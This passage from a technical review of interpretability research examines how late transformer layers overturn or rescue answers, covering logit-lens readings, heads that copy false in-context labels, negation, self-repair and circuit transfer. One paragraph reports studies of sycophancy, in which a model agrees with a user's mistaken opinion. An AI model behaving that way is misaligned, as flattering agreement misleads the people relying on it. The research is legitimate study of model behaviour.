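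| GPT-2 XL | False | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Correct | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

In GPT-J, removing the late layers raises accuracy on prompts with false examples by 10.3 points, so those layers must have turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 10.3% of these prompts. Nearly all of this effect comes from attention. The effect is much weaker in the other two models, and GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

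Removing the late layers undoes only part of the harm. In the full GPT-J, false examples lower accuracy by 28 points compared with correct ones. Without the late layers, they still lower it by 16 points, so more than half of the damage is already present by layer 16.

### The heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy the false labels. If $a_i$ is the attention that a head pays to the label of example $i$, and there are $c$ possible labels, the head's score is

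$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{c-1} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{other classes}} a_i.$$

A head gets a high score if it attends from "beet" to the labels of "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" but not to those of "hockey" and "horse". The scores are low in the early layers and rise around the critical layers.

The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, were chosen using only the toy task. Setting them to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between false and correct examples on the 14 other datasets, and accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. On the toy task, the five heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random heads showed almost no difference.

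This is strong evidence that the five heads cause part of the effect, since the experimenters chose them on one task and tested them on fourteen others. But most of the gap remains unexplained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that setting a head to zero may itself disturb the model.

Belrose and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and found overthinking in additional models, including BLOOM-560M. So the effect doesn't depend on the logit lens, which works poorly on BLOOM. But it varies with the wording of the prompt. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy rose and then fell with 10 of 15 prompt formats, four didn't show this pattern, and one gave poor results with both correct and false examples.

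### Following the examples can be right

Scoring "sport" as an error for "beet" assumes that the prompt asks for the true category. But if 40 examples all swap the labels the same way, a reader could reasonably take them as an instruction to swap labels too. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) describes the false-example prompts as a two-step task in which the model first classifies the text and then swaps the label.

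Ye and colleagues studied a similar task with numbers. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the expected answer to "3+3=" is 7. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the expected answer to 86% of these problems. They then replaced the outputs of six late attention heads with those from a prompt with ordinary sums. The model gave the ordinary sum every time, so its accuracy on the altered task fell to 0%. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

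Late heads that apply a rule from the examples can therefore cause overthinking or its reverse, depending on which answer the experimenter scores as right. The same six heads show both effects when the model adds in base 8, where each column carries at 8 instead of 10. Some sums, such as 60 + 16 = 76, are the same in both bases. In 100 sums of this kind, the model wrongly changed the answer in seven, and it changed none of them once the experimenters disabled the heads. In 100 sums where both digits needed changing, the model got 16 right with the heads and none without them.

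### When the text contradicts a picture

In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models that take images as well as text. They asked questions where the text contradicts the picture. For example, the picture shows a red car, the text describes it as blue, and the question asks for the colour. Their layer analysis used only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts when the text agreed with the picture.

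At each layer, they used a logit lens to compare the probabilities of the two answers:

$$r_l = \log \frac{p_l(\text{red})}{p_l(\text{blue})}.$$

A positive value means that the picture's answer is more probable than the text's. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, when the final answer followed the text, the average ratio was positive in the early and middle layers and turned negative in the late ones. Li and colleagues call this late-layer textual override. But a positive ratio doesn't mean that "red" was ever the model's top prediction, since the ratio would be positive even if "red" had a probability of 0.02% and "blue" 0.01%.

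They also found sharp late changes on questions the model got right. For each question, they located the layer where the distribution changed most and compared the average ratio before and after that layer. The ratio moved towards the text in 85% of cases where the model followed the text, and towards the picture in 89% of cases where it followed the picture.

These percentages are less informative than they look, because the ratio would move in these directions even if the early layers favoured neither word. A run that ends in "blue" has to finish with a negative ratio, and a run that ends in "red" with a positive one. Still, the 89% shows why exiting early isn't a general solution, since an exit before the change would often miss a shift towards the right answer.

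Li and colleagues' remedy brings back an earlier prediction only if it was confident and then lost most of its probability. Let $c$ be the probability of the top token at the layer where the distribution changes most, and $\rho$ the share of that probability that survives to the last layer (at most 1). The earlier layer's logits get a weight of

$$\lambda = c\,(1 - \rho),$$

and the final logits get the rest. If "red" falls from 80% to 10%, then $\rho = 0.125$ and $\lambda = 0.7$. If it stays at 80%, $\lambda$ is 0 and the output doesn't change.

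This raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on the conflicting questions from 42.4% to 49.5%. Always using the layer three-quarters of the way through the network gave 45.9%. DoLa, an existing method that contrasts early and late layers without checking for an override, lowered the accuracy of another model, InstructBLIP, from 39.6% to 32.7%.

The rule restores a confident earlier answer whether or not it is right, so it would also bring back wrong answers that the late layers had correctly replaced. This does little harm on the conflicting questions because the text there is always wrong. The rule also helped on an object recognition test without conflicting text, raising LLaVA-1.6's F1 score from 85.4 to 88.2.

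### Wrong answers that take hold early

Many wrong answers don't replace a right one from an earlier layer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, asked Qwen3-Omni, which accepts sound as well as text, about short audio clips. The model answered each question once from the sound and once from its own written caption. In one case, it answered "lion" from the sound of a roar but "wolf" from the caption.

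Fan and colleagues took 73 clips that the model got right from the sound and wrong from the caption, and applied the logit lens to the caption runs. The wrong concept took over at a median depth of 12% of the network, and in 85% of the clips it did so before the output layer. In a separate comparison of real clips with silence, the sound first gave the right answer a detectable advantage at about 12% depth too, so the wrong concepts usually appeared about as early as the right ones do. They report that the model typically didn't revise the wrong concepts.

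This is compatible with the findings on pictures. The picture of the red car contains the right answer, and the text competes with it, but the caption leaves out the detail that would identify the lion, so the late layers may have no right answer to overturn.

The depth of 12% is also uncertain. Fan and colleagues describe logit-lens readings in early layers as noisy and limit their main claims to the middle of the network. When they replaced the sound with silence, the early layers still favoured the correct option out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. An early reading can therefore favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the clip.

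There is only weak evidence that sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, is a case of overthinking. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) finds that the preference for the user's answer emerges in the middle to late layers. But once the prompt contains an opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the right answer, so the late layers have little to override. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives a possible reason. In its patching experiments, the user's opinion starts to affect the model's output at around layer 12, before the model begins retrieving the answer at layer 17 with different attention heads.

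### Lower confidence and blank answers

A late layer can also lower the probability of a right answer for a good reason. Training penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token, so confident errors are very costly. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model's favourite is right 90% of the time. If the model always gives its favourite 99.9%, the average loss is

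$$-0.9\ln 0.999 - 0.1\ln 0.001 \approx 0.69.$$

If the model gives its top answer a probability of 90%, the average loss is about 0.33. A last layer that lowers the model's confidence from 99.9% to 90% would therefore halve the loss without changing any answers.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a mechanism in the last layer that could overturn a right answer. Most of the attention heads there attend to the first position in the text and add common tokens such as "and" and "a". The MLP then moves the residual stream away from the right answer and towards an average of all the tokens. Usually this would only lower the answer's probability, but if the answer is barely ahead, a common token could overtake it.

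The largest reversal in the family-story experiments occurs on stories with ten hops, where Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy reaches up to 50% at intermediate layers and drops to 10% at the last one. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports that the top token at the last layer is often a row of underscores, like the blank on a worksheet. The study suggests this may be partly because the prompts ended mid-sentence and didn't use the chat format used in the model's later training.

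The drop means that the model lost the right answer on at least 40 of the 100 stories, which is overthinking on a large scale by the definition above. But a blank doesn't show that the model has changed its answer about the family, since "daughter" could still rank just below the underscores and above the 13 other family words. The late layers would then have changed only how the model responds.

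The study also found a milder version of this in nearly every model. The total probability of the family words dipped in the final layers, and the entropy of the distribution rose again after falling. This fits the idea that the last layers reduce overconfidence, but it would also happen if they were shifting probability to other ways of continuing the sentence.

### When an answer is decodable but never given

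In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. The model answered 14 when spaces separated the words and 10 when commas did. A linear readout recovers the true count almost perfectly from most layers, and Venkatesh concludes that an MLP in layer 26 of 28 overwrites a correct count.

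Replacing this MLP's output with an average from lists of different words moved the logits towards the right answer at every list length tested, which is good evidence that the MLP contributes to the error. There is much weaker evidence that it overwrites a *correct* count. Just before layer 26, the logit lens shows "10" for a list of ten, but it also shows "10" for lists of 11 and 12. With the MLP's output replaced, the model answered 11 for a list of ten and 13 for a list of 12. The linear readout doesn't resolve this, because longer lists make longer prompts. It could be measuring prompt length, which the model may not use as a count.

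*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies factual questions that models answer wrongly even though the right answer can be decoded from an intermediate layer. Using three readouts and a randomised control, it finds that whether an answer is decodable is separable from whether the model selects it. Increasing the support for the right answer inside the model corrected most of the errors in most of the models. This shows how a researcher could correct the output, but the model may never have been about to give the right answer.

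### Reversals and the three accounts

In its pure form, the truncation account predicts that late layers matter only on hard inputs, where they continue the work of the earlier ones. The white square and the false labels don't fit this prediction, because both make late components change the answer without adding steps to the original question. Even if conflicting information counts as making an input hard, the heads in GPT-J that copy false labels do a different job instead of continuing to classify the text.

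The reversals are less of a problem for the fixed-depth account. The heads that copy false labels may well copy correct ones too. If so, with correct examples they would support an answer that the model already favours, which could be why removing them reduces accuracy so little. The same heads would run in the same layers on both kinds of prompt, and only the labels they copy would differ.

The counting error suggests something similar. With spaces, the MLP in layer 26 raises the wrong answer by 1.75 logits relative to the right one. With commas, it raises the right answer by 4.13 logits relative to the wrong one. The MLP is active in both formats and has a larger effect on this comparison when the model counts correctly. This suggests a different explanation from Venkatesh's claim that commas disengage the MLP.

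As with "Austin" and "Houston", accuracy alone can't show whether GPT-J's copying heads also work this way. A better test would measure how much the heads add to the right label's lead when the examples are correct. If they add about as much as they add to a false label when the examples are incorrect, the same mechanism is running on both prompts. If they add almost nothing unless the labels conflict with the text, they are a separate mechanism that only some inputs trigger.

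## Right answers that depend on the last layers

In late correction, the reverse of overthinking, the intermediate layers favour a wrong answer and the last layers replace it with the right one. The output alone doesn't show whether this happened or the model favoured the right answer all along. To check, researchers can weaken the last layers on questions that the intact model gets right and see which answers stay right. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that, on average, late layers mostly refine the output distribution, but an average can hide a minority of answers that would be wrong without those layers.

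### Pairs of prompts with opposite answers

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, used 278 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair share two candidate answers and differ only in a detail that reverses which one is right, such as the word "not". For prompt $x$ and layer $l$, the margin is the logit-lens score of one candidate minus that of the other. Deng then subtracts one prompt's margin from the other's:

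$$m_x(l) = \text{logit}_l(t_1) - \text{logit}_l(t_2), \qquad \mathrm{DiD}(l) = m_a(l) - m_b(l).$$

This "difference in differences" cancels any preference that both prompts share, such as a general bias towards "Yes". In an invented example with a 32-layer model, prompt $a$ is "The shop is open. Can Ben go in?", prompt $b$ replaces "open" with "not open", and the margin is "Yes" minus "No".

| Layer | Margin for "open" | Margin for "not open" | Difference |
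|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 32 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 |

Deng treats the sign of the final difference as the model's decision. If an earlier layer has the opposite sign, the model leans towards the wrong answer there. The size of the lean is the largest opposite-sign difference in the layers from 25% to 90% of the way through the network, which is 0.6 here.

A negative difference shows only that "not" has pushed the scores in the wrong direction by that layer. The model may still favour the right answer on one of the prompts. At layer 20, for example, "Yes" leads on both prompts and is the right answer to the first.

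The same problem affects the final layer. If the last row were 4.0 and 1.0, the difference would still be positive, but the model would answer "Yes" to both questions. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B often does this. Negation moved its scores in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs, but the right candidate scored higher on only 50.5% of negated prompts. Deng reports pair accuracy of at least 97% for every model. If that accuracy uses the sign of the difference, some of the pairs counted as right may contain a wrong answer.

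### Moving a state into a neutral prompt

To check the lens, Deng copied states from the middle layers into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. Across all 278 pairs and twelve models, the copied states pushed the output towards the wrong candidate. This is better evidence than a lens reading because the model's own later layers process the state. But in the original run, those layers can also attend to the word "not", which they can't do in the neutral prompt. So a state that leads to the wrong answer there may just be unfinished.

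The transplant, a causal test, also exposed a large measurement problem. For Llama, the logit lens gave an average lean of 0.72, while the transplant gave 0.023. The two numbers come from different prompts, so their ratio doesn't cleanly estimate the lens's error. Still, the transplant gave about 0.30 for the matching Qwen2.5 model, so the lean the lens shows in Llama is mostly absent from the transplant results.

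The tuned lens had the opposite problem. A lens trained on the same kind of pairs shrank the lean toward the wrong answer, and a lens trained on general text brought it back. Deng concludes that the lens trained on pairs had learned to correct for the effect it was meant to measure. It could do so only because the middle layers already contain information that predicts the right answer, even while their logit-lens scores favor the wrong one.

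### Weakening the last blocks

Deng then scaled down what each of the last 15% of blocks (layers) adds to the residual stream:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \alpha f_l(h_{l-1}),$$

with $\alpha$ between 1, the normal run, and 0. At $\alpha = 0$, accuracy on the 278 pairs fell only from 98% to 95% in Qwen2.5-7B. The errors were concentrated, however. Among the third of pairs with the largest leans in the intact model, 11.0% flipped to the other answer, compared with none in the third with the smallest.

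The contrast was larger on a second set of 200 pairs about role binding, or who did what to whom (e.g. "the nurse called the pilot" and "the pilot called the nurse"). In this set, 29.3% of large-lean pairs and 3.4% of small-lean pairs flipped. Each third contains at most 67 pairs, so 29.3% represents at most 20 flips.

The definitions guarantee much of this pattern, which Deng calls causal confirmation that the late layers rescue the answer. When $\alpha = 0$, the last blocks add nothing, so the output is the logit lens's reading at about 85% of the depth. A pair therefore flips exactly when that reading has the wrong sign. Since 85% lies inside the window where Deng looks for leans, every pair that flips must have one. The experiment does show that some right answers need the last layers, but it isn't an independent test of whether the lean predicts which ones. The overlap in definitions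 may also explain why large-lean pairs flipped more often in Llama-3-8B (6.7% against none), where the transplant showed almost no lean.

We also can't tell from the flips how much the last layers contribute to each pair. They could add the same amount to every pair, as in the "Austin" and "Houston" example, and only the pairs where the right answer was still behind would flip without them. The fixed-depth account would predict this.

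### Compression and quantisation

Deng's compression experiments avoid the circularity, at least where the late layers still run, but in a damaged form. Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest directions. When Deng compressed the late MLPs of small Qwen2.5 models this way, large-lean pairs were three to seven times as likely to flip as small-lean ones. Compressing the middle MLPs produced no significant difference between the two groups.

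Quantisation, which stores every weight with fewer bits, served as a control because it damages all layers at once. The lean didn't predict which pairs flipped at 8 bits or at 3 bits. The final margin predicted flips better, with a correlation of about −0.3, so quantisation mostly flips answers that were already nearly tied.

The link to late layers is less clear in the larger models. Removing half the MLP channels in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B also flipped mainly large-lean pairs. Low-rank compression of the middle layers did the same on role binding. Large-lean pairs may therefore be fragile in general. Comparing pairs with the same final margin would help separate this fragility from dependence on the late layers.

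Another experiment gives firmer evidence that equal outputs can come from different processing. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in two ways, one rewarding only right answers and the other also penalising a wrong lean in the middle layers. The two versions got 100% and 99.6% of 240 new test items right. In the transplant test, the first version's wrong lean was 0.378, up from 0.230 before training, and the second's was 0.068. When the middle layers were compressed, their accuracies were 87.2% and 94.3%. The model evidently doesn't need the wrong lean to reach the right answers. However, the experiment compared two versions of a model rather than two inputs to the same version.

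### Late layers that make negation worse

Late layers can also spoil answers to negated questions. Zhou and colleagues asked six models to complete sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", where a common wrong answer is "bird". From a chosen layer onwards, they let each token attend only to itself and the first token, which stops the late attention heads from bringing in information from other tokens. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. All six models improved, but the reported gains somewhat overstate the benefit because they use the best starting layer for each model.

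This seems to contradict Deng's finding that late layers correct negation. Both results can be true because Deng's subtraction cancels out the effect that Zhou and colleagues found. If late heads add 3 logits to "bird" whether the sentence has "can fly" or "cannot fly", the difference in the "bird" logit between the two prompts doesn't change, but the negated prompt may now get the wrong answer. So the late layers could respond correctly to "not" and still add a bias that outweighs that response.

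### When other components compensate

Removing a component often changes what the rest of the model does, but all these experiments assume that it doesn't. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score lowered it less. These changes, which researchers call self-repair, restored about 70% of the lost score at middle layers.

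Self-repair can create a false difference between easy and hard inputs. Suppose a layer adds 2 logits to the right answer on both. If other components make up 70% of the drop on the easy input and none on the hard one, removing the layer lowers the right answer's logit by 0.6 on the easy input and 2 on the hard one. The hard input then seems to depend on the layer over three times as much, although the layer contributed equally to both. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single attention heads and found that the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original drop.

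This problem affects tests on the last layers less, because few components remain to compensate. But Rushing and Nanda found some repair even for heads in the last layer, which are followed only by the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation scales up what is left. This can change Deng's difference, because the two prompts may be scaled by different amounts, though it doesn't change which candidate leads on a single prompt.

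Researchers disagree about whether the compensating components are backups that switch on. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a known circuit that the smallest GPT-2 uses to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three main heads lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper describes the backups as dormant until the main heads fail.

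Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components respond all the time. Instead of removing a signal outright, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They found that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A component with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ contributes 0 in the intact model, so it looks dormant. Without the signal it contributes 1, as if it had switched on. With the signal at half strength it contributes 0.5, whereas a real switch might still contribute nothing.

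Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to measurements at three strengths and then tested intermediate ones. The predictions were typically off by no more than 9% of each component's range. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 neurons and other directions they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and most of these opposed the main signal. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the line. These results favour the view that the components respond at every strength over the view that they switch on at a certain point, although the team chose its main set of components for promoting or suppressing words related to truth.

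### Searching for a different path through the layers

In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) looked for sequences of layers that work as well as the full model or better. For each question, their algorithm tried up to 200 ways of skipping or repeating short runs of layers in a pretrained model, without changing any weights. For more than 75% of the questions the full model got right, it found a shorter sequence that still gave the right answer. It also found a sequence that gave the right answer for more than 60% of the questions the full model got wrong.

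The table shows the accuracy of three of the six models before and after the search, on ARC-Easy and on the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics dataset.

| Model | ARC-Easy | Easiest mathematics | Hardest mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 27.8% → 95.8% | 7.0% → 63.6% | 1.4% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 76.0% → 95.8% | 10.0% → 84.2% | 12.4% → 47.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 24.8% → 95.8% | 12.6% → 57.6% | 1.8% → 16.8% |

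Luck probably accounts for a large part of these gains, because the algorithm is given the right answer and keeps any path that produces it. ARC questions usually have four options, and eleven independent random guesses would include the right one 95.8% of the time. The 200 paths aren't independent, but all six models reach exactly 95.8% on ARC-Easy, including two that started near chance. This suggests the score reflects the search more than the models' ability to answer the questions. Lucky guesses are less likely in mathematics, where there are no options to choose from.

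The same three researchers' follow-up, *Skip a Layer or Loop It? Learning Program-of-Layers in LLMs* (2026), reports that a shorter path through the layers exists for 71.9% of right answers and corrects 34.0% of wrong ones. The researchers also trained a small network to choose a path without access to the answer. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy from 51.1% to 54.6% on the easiest mathematics and from 26.1% to 26.9% on the hardest. The search had raised accuracy by 47.3 and 31.7 points on those levels, though on a different sample of questions.

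In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) tested the role of luck directly. On visual puzzles turned into multiple-choice text, two-thirds of the paths that had seemed to work failed when the options came in a different order. They then chose paths using only a few solved examples of each task. On exam questions, using one path per subject helped two of seven models and hurt the other five. Using that path only when it made the model sufficiently more confident in its answer gave an average gain of 1.4 points. Gains were larger on the puzzles, where one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 27.1% to 42.9%. Some alternative paths therefore work, but far fewer than a search that uses the answer key suggests.

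Most of the helpful paths made one extra pass through a short block of early or middle layers. Giving every input the same extra pass helps little. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) repeated nine of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B and found no significant gain on two mathematics datasets.

The shorter paths are weak evidence for the truncation account, because a path counts as shorter even if it skips only one layer, and most models can lose one layer without changing their answer. The account also predicts that easy questions don't need the *last* layers, but in the first search, the paths for the smaller models mostly skipped middle layers and kept those at both ends. The follow-up reports that harder questions more often need skipped or repeated layers, but this is partly automatic, because the standard path fails more often on hard questions and only a changed path can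 correct a failure.

### A longer run or a separate corrector

If some right answers depend on the last layers, those layers might be continuing the work of the earlier ones, as in the truncation account. Or they might contain a mechanism that detects and reverses a lean toward the wrong answer, which would support the different-mechanism account. Weakening the last layers flips the same pairs in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two accounts.

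Negation offers some evidence for additional components. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" still gave the answer to the question without "not" in 37% to 71% of cases. When models answer correctly, specialised attention heads and MLP neurons suppress the retrieval of "Madrid" and promote another capital, such as "Paris". Zhou and colleagues also found suppression, but in their two main models it mattered less than attention in the middle layers, which builds a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" or "liquid". With this mechanism, the model does not have to reach a wrong answer first and then correct it.

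Earlier layers also matter more for some predictions than for others. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) reports that removing layers changes predictions more for sentences with nested clauses than for sentences with clauses side by side, and that this difference is usually clearer in earlier layers. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that removing layers 17 and 18, where the model's decision takes shape, did more harm than removing deeper ones. Heavily pruned models could no longer recover from an early bias towards a wrong answer, so the recovery may begin well before the last layers.

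*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds that the answers to small sums begin to appear at around layer 26 and those to large sums at layers 35 to 40. It suggests that the model may use different mechanisms for the two, but a single mechanism that needs more layers for large numbers would produce the same result.

A better test would adapt the method of Ahmad and colleagues. An experimenter could gradually strengthen the middle layers' lean toward the wrong answer and measure how much each late head and MLP adds to the right answer's lead. If a component contributes nothing until the wrong answer overtakes the right one, then contributes sharply more, it is probably a dedicated corrector. A contribution that grows linearly with the lean would be harder to interpret, because a dedicated corrector could also respond in proportion to the error. The experimenter would then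 have to check whether the same component also helps on pairs where the middle layers don't lean toward the wrong answer.

Repeating layers offers a second test. If the late layers continue what the middle layers do, an extra pass through the middle layers should restore some of the answers lost when the late layers are removed. If the late layers contain a separate corrector, the extra pass should help much less. The experimenter would have to choose the repeated block in advance, since a search over hundreds of blocks would restore some answers by luck. Small-lean pairs would serve as a control. If the extra pass spoils their answers too, it is damaging the stream, and its failure to help the large-lean pairs is not evidence for or against a corrector.

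## Comparing the circuits behind the same answer

Removing a layer shows whether the model's answer to a prompt depends on that layer, but the answers to two prompts can depend on the same layer through different attention heads and neurons. To learn whether the model uses the same circuit to answer "Austin" to an easy prompt and a hard one, researchers need to map the circuit for each prompt and compare the two.

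### How to find a circuit and compare two

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit. It pairs each prompt with a counterfactual, such as "The capital of Texas is" with "The capital of Georgia is". For every edge, the procedure estimates how much the lead of "Austin" over "Atlanta" would change if that edge carried its value from the Georgia prompt. It averages these estimates over hundreds of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects, for example the top 5%.

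The next step is the usual faithfulness test, with all the other edges set to their counterfactual values. Let $m$ be the lead of the right answer over the counterfactual one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. Suppose "Austin" leads by 4 logits in the full model, trails by 4 with every edge replaced, and leads by 2 when only the circuit is intact. The faithfulness is then 6/8, or 0.75. It exceeds 1 if the circuit gives a larger lead than the full model.

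The simplest way to compare two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the Dallas circuit has ten edges and the Texas circuit consists of four of them. The index is 4/10, or 0.4, even though the Dallas circuit contains all of the Texas circuit, as the truncation account predicts. If each circuit instead has seven edges and they share four, there are ten distinct edges in total, so the index is still 0.4, but each circuit has three edges that the other lacks.

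Fixing the size of the circuits makes it even harder to see that one lies inside the other. If both must contain 5% of the model's edges, the search pads the Texas circuit with unimportant edges until it is as large as the Dallas one.

The index also needs a baseline, because the search can find different circuits even when the prompts come from the same set. When Rai and colleagues ran it on two separate halves of one set of prompts, the index between the two circuits was only 0.58. For circuits of equal size, the share of edges in common is $2J/(1+J)$, so an index of 0.58 means they shared 73% of their edges. Two random sets of edges would have an index of 0.026.

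A more informative test is to find a circuit on one kind of prompt and measure its faithfulness on the other. The first circuit transfers if it is about as faithful on the second kind of prompt as the circuit found on those prompts.

### Circuits for variants of one task

Rai and colleagues applied this test to four simple tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, finding which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote 32 variants that changed the wording, the kind of names or the complexity. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 to test it. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants that differed in one respect. A transfer counted as a failure if one variant's circuit, tested on the other variant, scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold.

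| Transfer | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| In both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

The index was about the same whether circuits transferred in both directions or only one. It can even point the wrong way, as it does for "10 + 50 =" and "10 + 30 + 20 =", which have the same answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for two-number and three-number sums have an index of only 0.36, lower than the median for pairs that failed in both directions. Yet each works on the other's sums as well as the circuit found on them, with scores of 0.90 on three-number sums and 0.93 on two-number ones. (A figure caption in the paper describes this pair as transferring one way, which these scores contradict.)

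The sums are the closest the study comes to comparing easy and hard inputs with the same answer, and they suggest a shared mechanism. But the two kinds of sum differ little in difficulty, since the model gets about 97% of both right.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the study's best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, compare ordinary names with labels such as "Person X". But some of the failures are narrow. In one, a circuit scored 0.92 on a variant whose own circuit scored 0.98. The noise threshold accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which clearly affects the circuit's edges. Two circuits for the *same* variant might therefore sometimes fail this test too.

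A high score doesn't guarantee a single mechanism either. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But when Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. About 28% of the shared circuit's edges appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. Pooling easy and hard prompts before the search could hide a difference between their circuits in the same way.

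### Why one-way transfer fits the truncation account

The truncation account predicts one-way transfer. If the model answers the Texas prompt with only the first part of the Dallas mechanism, the Dallas circuit should work for both prompts, but the Texas circuit should fail on the Dallas prompt because it lacks the later part.

Llama shows this pattern on sentences with two or three names. The two-name prompts are the drink sentences from the backup-head experiments, where John gives a drink to "Mary". In the three-name prompts, Mary, John and Sam go to the store, John and Mary give the drink, and the answer is "Sam". The three-name circuit scores 0.98 on both sets of prompts, while the two-name circuit scores 0.90 on two-name prompts and only 0.57 on three-name prompts.

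These scores don't show which layers contain the missing edges. Truncation would require them to be in the later layers, where the longer computation continues. But a third name might instead require extra edges in the early layers to detect it.

A circuit can also transfer in only one direction when neither prompt obviously needs more steps than the other. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a list of eight objects in eight boxes and asked about one box, which takes one lookup whichever box it is. The circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.93. The circuit for the eighth object did work on questions about the first.

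Sometimes transfer looks one-way because one of the circuits is poor. On the same task, Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scores 0.41 on its own prompts and 0.47 on lists of four. The four-object circuit scores 0.73 on its own prompts and 0.90 on lists of three. This pair counts as one-way transfer, but the three-object circuit describes both kinds of prompt about equally badly. Only low scores fail the test, so the eight-object circuit passes on lists of two with a score of 1.98, almost twice the effect it should reproduce.

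### When the harder prompt only adds connections

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the circuits for harder prompts contain the whole circuit for easier ones, but not in the way truncation predicts. They studied the smallest GPT-2 on the drink sentences, using a circuit that earlier researchers had found. According to the standard description, this circuit finds the name that appears twice ("John"), suppresses it, and outputs the other name.

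Inserting "Mary was happy", so that both names appear twice, makes the task harder, and adding another sentence about Mary makes it harder still. The answer is still "Mary", but the model's average lead for the right name falls from 3.48 logits to 2.12 with one extra sentence and 1.23 with two.

The original circuit did better than the full model on the harder prompts, with leads of 2.72 and 3.17. The test disabled the connections that carry the information that "Mary" was also repeated, because they lie outside the circuit. The circuit therefore suppressed "John" without the conflicting information that the full model receives. Restoring those connections lowered the leads to 1.62 and 0.97, which are 77% and 79% of the full model's.

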